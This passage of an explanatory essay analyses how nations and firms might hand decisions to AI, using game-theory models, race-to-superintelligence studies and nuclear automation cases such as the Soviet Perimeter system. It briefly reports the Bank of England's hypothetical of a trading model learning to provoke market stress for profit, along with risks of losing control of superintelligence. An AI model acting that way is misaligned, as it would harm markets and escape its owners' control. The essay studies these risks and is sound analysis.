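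There is some dispute about the causes. The Chicago exchange's owner objected that the fund company's order was a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They said his large orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. If the authorities were right, some of the pressure on the American market came from a trader in another country.

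None of this required modern AI, and the fund company's program was simple. Better software might have detected that buyers were disappearing, but it might also have tried, like everyone else's, to sell before the others did.

### What central banks have found about AI in finance

Financial authorities have mostly identified ways AI could cause a crisis, and have said less about how likely one is. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together, and that many firms might depend on the same few AI suppliers. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked data.

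In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and act to make stress more likely, even if nobody told it to. This would be worse than programs merely selling at the same time, but the Bank presented it as a risk and did not claim to have observed it.

Full delegation was rare in British finance in 2024. In a survey that year by two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about 55% of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the 2% figure may be out of date.

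Funds that already use AI provide a little evidence. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed American share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI-driven funds also traded more heavily during the market panic of March 2020. But these funds are few and unusual, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a pension fund would do with an AI model.

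An experiment at the US Federal Reserve gives some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) put language models through classic experiments on herd behaviour, in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their private information than human participants had, and herded less. However, they did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

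This is good news about one cause of crashes, but it has little bearing on the ten funds with the same trigger. Those funds sell together because they have the same information and model, and they would do so even if they couldn't see each other. Traders who ignore the crowd are a safeguard only if they trade for different reasons.

### States that need their citizens less

Even some governments that never face a fair election have practical reasons to look after their citizens, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these reasons, and that competition between states would encourage governments to let this happen.

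The paper starts with states that historically needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and so had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. The paper contrasts such states with "rentier states," which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that does not need to tax its people has less reason to listen to them, and it can use that income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

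Profits from AI might have the same effect as oil. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a policy that lowers wages by a tenth costs it 8% of its revenue. If wages provide only 20%, the same policy costs it 2%. (These shares are again invented.) The second government may still care about its workers, but it has much less revenue to lose by neglecting them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push governments to delegate more to AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation might lose ground to one that hands more of this work to AI. If some countries refuse the economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. The paper quotes what MacInnes and colleagues (2024) wrote about earlier technologies under competition: "what is effective becomes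 mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

As in the tax example, each government might prefer a world in which people kept their influence, but be unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices alone. However, while a government can reinstate a lost tax after an election, citizens who have lost their influence over the state may have no way to demand it back.

Critics object that this makes little sense if AI systems do what their owners want. A president or a company's shareholders could ask a capable AI whether a plan would leave them powerless, and would reject the plan if so. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people use AI to gain far too much power, which would be terrible for everyone else but would still leave humans in control.

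In public discussion of the paper, its authors have replied that stopping to ask is a disadvantage. If AI systems can work through a week of meetings in seconds, an organisation that waits for its human leaders to think will lose to one that doesn't. They also doubt that leaders have as much freedom as the objection assumes, since a chief executive who resists what the company needs to compete may lose the job. These replies are strongest where competition is severe enough to eliminate slow competitors. That is true of some markets but rarely of states, because large countries can survive decades of inefficiency.

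A second objection is that a rich automated economy could support everyone at little cost. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill. Citizens have some leverage over a government they fund, but in this economy the government would support them and have leverage over them instead. It is uncertain whether the government would abuse this. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably in part because its democratic institutions were established before the country found oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011) found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that dependence on natural resources does not generally make countries less democratic, although other political scientists disagree.

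The argument is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American output that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the change they fear had not shown up in that figure when they wrote. They also list cheaper administration and tighter control over the population as reasons for governments to adopt AI, and neither involves a foreign rival. A ruler who wants AI police because they won't join a revolt would want them even if every other country had promised not to use them.

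### AI agents in government offices

Governments have announced more delegation than they have carried out. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister for public procurement and promised it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had been working since January as a virtual assistant, helping people obtain documents through a government website. Rama said it would take over decisions about contracts step by step, and a presidential decree made him responsible for Diella.

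In January 2025, Abu Dhabi published a strategy to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and more than 200 planned AI systems. The number of systems doesn't measure how many decisions officials would give up, since a program that fills in forms would count as much as one that decides who gets a permit.

Neither case fits the theory of rivalry between states very closely. Rama's stated reason was corruption at home. Abu Dhabi wanted to be first, but a small, rich government may want that more for prestige and investment than out of fear of falling behind. If either experiment saves a lot of money, other governments may feel more pressure to copy it.

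### One model for banks and armies

A government that wanted to delegate its economy to AI but keep people in charge of its army would find the two hard to separate, because a general-purpose model that reads contracts for a bank can also read intelligence reports. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all sell their models to businesses too. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo strengthened the connection by setting a 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models.

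As a result, restraint in one area can look harmful in the other. If a country slows the commercial use of AI, its AI companies earn less and have fewer customers who might find faults in their products, and its armed forces have a weaker industry to buy from. Military leaders may therefore oppose a rule that limits the use of AI in bank lending. Wilkinson and colleagues say the United States and China see AI as essential to their global position, which makes it harder for either to treat an economic limit as purely economic.

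Rival governments may also be unable to tell from the outside whether a new data centre serves hospitals or helps to choose military targets, and a government that cannot tell will probably plan for the military use. Civilian and military systems could also share a flaw, for example if a bank and an army bought the same model and it misread a certain kind of document.

Dasdan (2025) claims in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that civilian and military AI are inseparable, which helps to make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons were. This is a preliminary, single-author working paper, and "inseparable" is too strong. The EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI in lending and hiring but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, even if both rely on the same underlying model. Laws can distinguish between two decisions more easily than between two pieces of software. A country could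 require a person to approve every military strike while letting machines approve car loans, but its rivals would see its booming AI industry long before they saw any proof that a person was approving the strikes.

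## When is it rational for a country to hold back?

A country has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of a decision if handing it to AI would bring more risk than advantage. Whether it would can depend on what other countries do. A government might be willing to hold back if its rivals do too, but not if holding back alone would leave it at too great a disadvantage. In other cases, it might want to delegate only as long as its rivals don't.

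Game theorists study such choices with simplified models, in which a government is rational if it does whatever serves its country best, given what it expects other governments to do. Real governments don't always behave like this, but the models are still useful for working out what a promise, an inspection or a threat would have to achieve.

### A small model of delegation

Suppose two hostile neighbours each run air defences along a shared border. Each can *retain* the decision to fire, so that an officer approves every shot, or *delegate* it to software. (This model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.)

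If only one country delegates, it gains *a* from faster defences and the other country loses *b*. If both delegate, these effects cancel. Delegation also creates a risk that software will fire at the wrong aircraft and start a clash in which each country loses *L*. The chance of this is *p* if one country delegates and *q* if both do, so each country's average loss from accidents is *pL* or *qL*. For example, a 2% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 2.

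Each country gets 0 if both retain and −*qL* if both delegate. If only one delegates, it gets *a* − *pL* and the other gets −*b* − *pL*. The table shows what a country gets in three versions of the model, all with *pL* = 2.

| | Both retain | It delegates alone | It retains alone | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 3, *b* = 3, *qL* = 4** | 0 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| ***a* = 1, *b* = 3, *qL* = 4** | 0 | −1 | −5 | −4 |
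| ***a* = 3, *b* = 3, *qL* = 8** | 0 | 1 | −5 | −8 |

A country should compare the first two results in each row if it expects its neighbour to retain decisions, and the last two if it expects its neighbour to delegate them.

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating is better whether the neighbour retains (1 instead of 0) or delegates (−4 instead of −5). Both countries therefore delegate and get −4, when they could both have had 0 by retaining.

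In the middle row, the advantage of delegating alone is smaller than the harm from the accidents it would cause. A country would rather retain if its neighbour retains, but if its neighbour delegates, it would rather delegate too than be the only one with slower defences. This is an assurance game. It is stable for both countries to retain or for both to delegate, because neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

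The bottom row is a game of chicken. Each country would like to be the only one to delegate, but if the other delegates, it does better by holding back (−5) than by delegating too (−8).

If two countries' software systems each had a 2% chance of causing an accident, and neither affected the other, the chance of at least one accident would be just under 4%. If the chance were 8% instead, the systems would be making each other more dangerous, perhaps because one treats the other's mistaken shot as an attack.

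A country gains by delegating first if *a* is greater than *pL*, and by following a neighbour that has delegated if *b* is greater than the extra risk, *qL* − *pL*. If neither is true, as with *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *qL* = 8, each country leaves the decision to humans regardless of what the other does, so there is no coordination problem. Decisions to launch nuclear weapons may come close to this case for most governments.

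### What each game calls for

In the prisoner's dilemma, the countries need enforcement because each would gain 1 by breaking a promise to retain. Retaining would be the better choice if the expected penalty for breaking the promise were more than 1, so a penalty of 3 would work if inspectors caught half of all violations. If the countries face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did, losing future cooperation could be the penalty.

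In the assurance game, each country needs reassurance that its neighbour will retain. With the numbers above, a country should retain if it thinks the chance of this is more than 50%. At exactly 50%, retaining and delegating both give it an average payoff of −2.5. The threshold rises if falling behind would be worse, and would be 80% if *b* were 6 instead of 3.

In chicken, the countries need to settle who gives way. Once they have, neither gains by switching, because the country that retains would drop from −5 to −8 by delegating. But it has little reason to accept −5 unless it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one such bargain, a self-enforcing pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Two neighbours could also divide their border into two stretches and let each country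 delegate on one while the other retains. Each would then get −4 in total, compared with −16 if both delegated everywhere.

Reassurance can backfire in a game of chicken. If a country proves that it will keep its officers in charge, its neighbour learns that delegating is safe, so it delegates and gets 1 instead of 0. A government that misjudges which game it is in may therefore make things worse with a policy that looks sensible.

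### How much should rivals know about each other?

Most formal work on AI competition is about building powerful systems rather than delegating decisions to them. An early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking care slows it down. The highest-scoring team wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

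A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
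|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. If everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, so they have less reason to accept such a high risk.

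Less hostility helps. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

The finding that more knowledge of capabilities raises risk is less robust. Even in this model, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a later model and finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

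These results are about knowing what a rival can do, but in the air-defence example, what the neighbour has chosen to do matters more. Evidence that its officers still approve every shot could make both countries safer in the assurance game. Learning that its unused software is much faster than expected could make them less safe, because falling behind would be more dangerous. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore a reason for countries to be careful about which facts they share, but not a general argument against inspections.

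### Why safer technology can be more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to the question of delegation because it models using a risky technology as well as building it. Two states gradually learn more about the technology. At each step, they can wait, use the most powerful version they have, or use a weaker version that they understand better. The first to succeed gains a strategic advantage, but a disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

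*Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies a danger in races where one state is somewhat behind. If the rivals are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly capable, the weaker state will cut corners because doing so gives it a chance to win. The shared risk falls if it catches up, so the closest race is not always the most dangerous. If hostility is moderate, or the weaker state is too far behind, it waits.

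This probably applies to delegation too. An army with fewer officers and slower headquarters has more to gain from handing decisions to software, even if it has had less time to test that software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. If so, some nuclear powers may not hold back even when the strongest ones do.

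Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. This can happen in the assurance game from the small model of air defences. Both countries are initially retaining, so each gets 0. Engineers then make the software much safer, reducing *pL* from 2 to 0.8 and *qL* from 4 to 1.6. Delegating alone now gives a country 0.2, so each has a reason to delegate even if it trusts the other to retain. Both delegate, and each ends up with −1.6. There are more accidents than before because the safer software is now in use.

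If both countries were already delegating, the same improvement in software safety would still help them, raising their result from −4 to −1.6. The model also leaves out benefits that don't come at a rival's expense, such as lower costs or fewer mistakes than a tired officer would make. With enough of these benefits, both countries could be better off delegating.

### Is the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma?

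People who think an AI race is unavoidable often argue that if their country doesn't build a powerful system, someone worse will. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies this as the logic of a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and care most about survival. It argues that both assumptions are reasons not to race.

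If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals might attack to stop a country from finishing it. Losing control of the finished system would threaten the country's survival. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over everyone else, which could end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country would rather not race if it trusted its rival not to, which makes the situation an assurance game, or trust dilemma.

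They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. On the reading that fits their argument, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That is much lower than the 50% needed in the air-defence example, because mutual restraint is worth much more than any other outcome. But the numbers are illustrative, and a country that valued racing alone at 12 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

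Another of the paper's examples shows how much the decision to hold back depends on trust in the other country. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

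Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would hardly do. On this view, American officials could be racing against a rival that would have been content to hold back. But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the danger, raised in *The Manhattan Trap*, that a country would attack a rival's data centres. Attacking a nuclear-armed country would be extremely risky, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly finished.

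In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model, losing without one is worth 0.

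According to the paper's formulas, evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology both race if the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. The thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9 if the loser still gets half the value of a win.

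If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The calculation also makes pausing look like a fairly small sacrifice. In it, if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, so a pause only delays the prize. A permanent ban would give neither state that prize, so it would be harder to justify by self-interest.

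Other models allow for more than one answer. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model that accounts for states’ beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

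The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a country could race alone and expect to come out ahead, rather than about game theory. Someone who expects to control a superintelligence and use it to dominate rivals will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects a war or a loss of control will see an assurance game. Neither can point to past experience, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

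### How delegation differs from a race

Fear of extinction is a much weaker reason to hold back on most delegation. According to Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race have reason to hold back only if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning. An accident with a cheap drone or a trading program will rarely do that much harm to the country that uses it. Its neighbours may suffer much of the harm, which gives the country even less reason to be careful.

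A country that delegates later than its rival can often catch up, perhaps with a software update. It may lose ships or money in the meantime, but not a one-time contest for supremacy. It can also put people back in charge if the system performs badly. Both make falling behind less frightening and restraint easier.

Race models also mostly leave out what happens when rival systems operate at the same time. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a second racer adds little danger. With evenly matched states and the assumptions above, the chance of catastrophe is about 12% if one state races and 15% if both do. But two automated air defences both keep running and may react to each other, which could make delegation by both sides far more dangerous than delegation by one. This is why chicken can arise in the small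 model but does not appear between evenly matched states in the race described by Roussel and colleagues.

The optimism about monitoring in *The Manhattan Trap* is the part of its argument that applies least well to delegation. Katzke and Futerman think countries could monitor a ban on superintelligence because building superintelligence would take huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI. They consider arms control for AI in general "unlikely to succeed" because military and civilian uses look nearly the same and AI will be everywhere in both. Delegation has this problem too, because neither country can see whether people or AI make the other's decisions.

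### Misjudged risks, more countries and self-interested leaders

So far, both governments have known the risks. Now suppose that one country in the assurance game thinks accidents are only a quarter as likely as they are. It believes that *pL* is 0.5 and *qL* is 1, so delegating looks better whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour knows the true risks and would have preferred that both retain. But once it realises that the first country will delegate, its best choice is to delegate as well, which leaves both with −4.

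Overestimating the risks can instead leave both countries better off. If both countries in the prisoner's dilemma believed that the risks were twice as high as they are, each would retain control regardless of what the other did, and both would get 0 instead of −4.

For this reason, Roussel and colleagues focus on how dangerous governments *think* AI is. They argue that concern is rising, and point to public letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But governments give up little by signing a declaration, and the trend is mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

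Governments may find it easier to correct their mistakes about delegation than about superintelligence. The friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot air defences in 2003 and the flash crash of 2010 were small enough to learn from. But governments have less warning about a system that has not yet failed, and the first serious accident may be too large to learn from.

A mistake becomes more likely as the number of countries grows. If each country has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10% with two countries and 40% with ten. Rendall and colleagues raise this concern about superintelligence, where the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a survey that found 72 projects on human-level AI in 37 countries in 2020.

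One careless country matters less for most kinds of delegation. A country that automates its border defences, for example, endangers its neighbours far more than countries on the other side of the world. But the pressure to delegate can still spread, because one country may push its neighbour to delegate, and the neighbour's other rivals may then follow, even if they have no quarrel with the first country. Financial markets are more tightly connected, so a two-country model is a poor guide to them.

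The models also treat each country as a single person, but the leader who decides may not share the country's interests. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidents, who face an election every four years and may put short-term gains first. Suppose a leader in the assurance game knows the true risks but expects to be out of office when three-quarters of the accidents happen. If the leader ignores those accidents, delegating looks as attractive as it did to the overconfident government.

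Companies may also gain from exaggerating a foreign threat. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. If lobbyists persuaded a government that its loss from falling behind would be 6 when it would really be 3, the government would need to be 80% confident that its neighbour would hold back, instead of 50%, before doing the same. It might then delegate even though both countries would have kept a promise to hold back.

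Self-interest can also make leaders more cautious than their country's interests require. Voters may never notice that AI lets a missile defence system react two seconds faster, but they would if the system shot down an airliner. A leader who expects to lose office over such an accident might insist that an officer approve every shot, even when the country would gain by delegating.

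## Does handing a decision to a machine make threats and promises more believable?

A government may hand a decision to a machine to influence other governments, even if the machine decides no better or faster than a person would. Countries sometimes make threats or promises that would hurt them to carry out, and their rivals know that a leader can back out. A rival may take the threat or promise more seriously if it sees that a machine with fixed instructions will make the decision.

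Economists call it strategic delegation when someone hands a decision to an agent with fixed instructions in order to change how others behave. The agent can be a person, a company or a machine, and most of the theory is older than modern AI.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would leave both sides better off. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, her best choice is to accept $16,000.

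An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling pointed out that an agent's instructions may be difficult or impossible to change, which helps if the other side can see this.

The tactic fails if both sides use it. Suppose the seller has also made a bet, and will forfeit $5,000 if she accepts less than $19,000. Now no price suits both of them, so they lose a sale that would have left them $5,000 better off in total.

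### How a manager's bonus affects competitors

*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) worked out the mathematics for companies. In both, owners care only about profit but may earn more by telling their managers to pursue something else.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 60 minus the total number of units the two firms sell. Each firm's manager chooses how much to sell. An owner can reward the manager for profit alone, or add a bonus of 12 for each unit sold and cut the manager's basic salary to match, so that the bonus costs nothing overall. Each firm then earns the following profit:

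| | The other firm pays no bonus | The other firm pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **A firm that pays no bonus earns** | 400 | 256 |
| **A firm that pays the bonus earns** | 448 | 288 |

Without bonuses, each manager sells 20 units. If one firm introduces the bonus, its manager sells 28, and the other manager cuts back to 16 because selling more would push the price down too far. The firm with the bonus gains only because its competitor sells less.

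A secret bonus would not have this effect. The competitor would keep selling 20 units, the manager with the bonus would sell 26, and the firm's profit would fall from 400 to 364. The same would happen if the competitor saw the bonus but suspected that the owner had privately told the manager to ignore it.

If both owners pay the bonus, each firm earns 288, instead of the 400 it would earn if neither did. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the managers follow their instructions perfectly.

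Visible instructions can also make competition gentler. Fershtman and Judd found that if firms compete by setting prices, an owner gains by rewarding a manager for keeping the price high, because the other firm then raises its price too. Both firms earn higher profits at their customers' expense. Strategic delegation therefore leads to more conflict when the rival would respond to toughness by retreating, and to less when the rival would get tougher itself.

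### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system that Western writers often call Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear threat. It entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter added another way to send the launch order, by radio from rockets flying over the missile fields.

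The rockets are the best-documented part. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to describe a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

How much Perimeter could decide on its own is much less certain. Blair described a system that was almost fully automatic once the General Staff, the Soviet military's high command, had switched it on. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, it would compose and send a launch order, with only a small team present to carry out mechanical tasks. Most later accounts say it would instead have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officials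 have also contradicted each other. In 1992 one general said the country had an automatic system for use in a crisis, and another said the leadership had considered one and rejected it as too dangerous.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives a more cautious account. If early-warning systems reported an attack, Soviet leaders could issue a "preliminary command," which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were lost, a reserve post could order retaliation. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the officers there would have had.

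He also describes Soviet documents about a version much closer to Schelling's idea. In a period of high tension, the Soviet Union would have switched on a fully automatic mode and told its adversary it had done so. According to the documents, the idea had too little support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

As built, Perimeter was a poor example of strategic delegation because it was secret. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not yet announced it. Perimeter became public knowledge only after the Soviet Union collapsed. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it years later to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

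Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), explains the secrecy by saying that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves." A leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but waiting after a real one might mean losing the ability to retaliate. Perimeter made waiting less risky, because retaliation was likely even if the leader died. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, one of Thompson's Russian sources, as saying the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads."

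This is plausible, and it fits Podvig's account of a procedure that let leaders wait for proof. But Perimeter was probably only part of the reason they could wait. Podvig notes that Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack anyway. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Officers in a protected bunker can also reassure a leader, so the calming effect doesn't require handing the decision to a machine. Blair wrote that American commanders had long had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This arrangement has its own danger, because an officer may act without good reason, but it keeps a person involved who can doubt the sensors.

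In 2019, the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own automated system to guarantee retaliation. A reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster."

### Testing automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but an aggressor could also use an automated system to protect its conquests. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on another nuclear power is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation could make such threats more believable, because a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. They first posted the work as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

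The argument was tested on members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

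The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers, compared with the threat under Putin's control.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected chance of a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes** | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| **Support for intervening** | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
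| **Expected chance of accidental nuclear use** | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of participants strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin was in control. Participants in that survey read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence in 2024 because it might have exaggerated the effect. The automated threat still seemed more believable, but it no longer clearly reduced support for intervening.

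The MPs were less willing to intervene against the automated threat, even though they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions. This doesn't fit the theory well, since automation is supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

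The MPs' result also comes from a small sample of 117, so a nine-point difference is about ten MPs. Each MP saw both versions, which makes a small sample more informative but may have helped some of them guess what the researchers expected.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to have drawbacks for Russia, such as more British support for military spending. They found no significant increase in the 2023 survey, perhaps because any nuclear threat alarms people so much that automation adds little. If so, a government that has already decided to make a nuclear threat might see little political disadvantage in automating it.

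A real government would first have to convince its enemy that the machine exists and is switched on. In the experiments, British and American intelligence confirm this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that convincing a real enemy would be extremely hard. A country is unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders rarely like giving up control, which makes the claim less plausible. And if automated threats work, a country has a reason to pretend that it has automated its weapons.

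One argument is that an automated threat may work even if the enemy doubts it. If a nuclear strike would be a loss of 1,000 and a country thinks there is only a 2% chance that the machine is real and will fire, intervening carries an expected loss of 20. That might be enough to make the country give up something worth 10 to it. The same doubts would weaken a threat with mild consequences far more.

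The closest thing to a real test came in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand during a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media. Trump did not back down, and announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev hadn't claimed that anyone had switched the system on, so the quarrel is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a serious automated threat.

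Automation might tempt weaker nuclear powers, which could include North Korea or even Pakistan, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Schwartz and Horowitz add countries losing a conventional war. These governments would have particular reason to want a threat that seems impossible to withdraw, but they might also have the least reliable sensors.

### Racing to commit first

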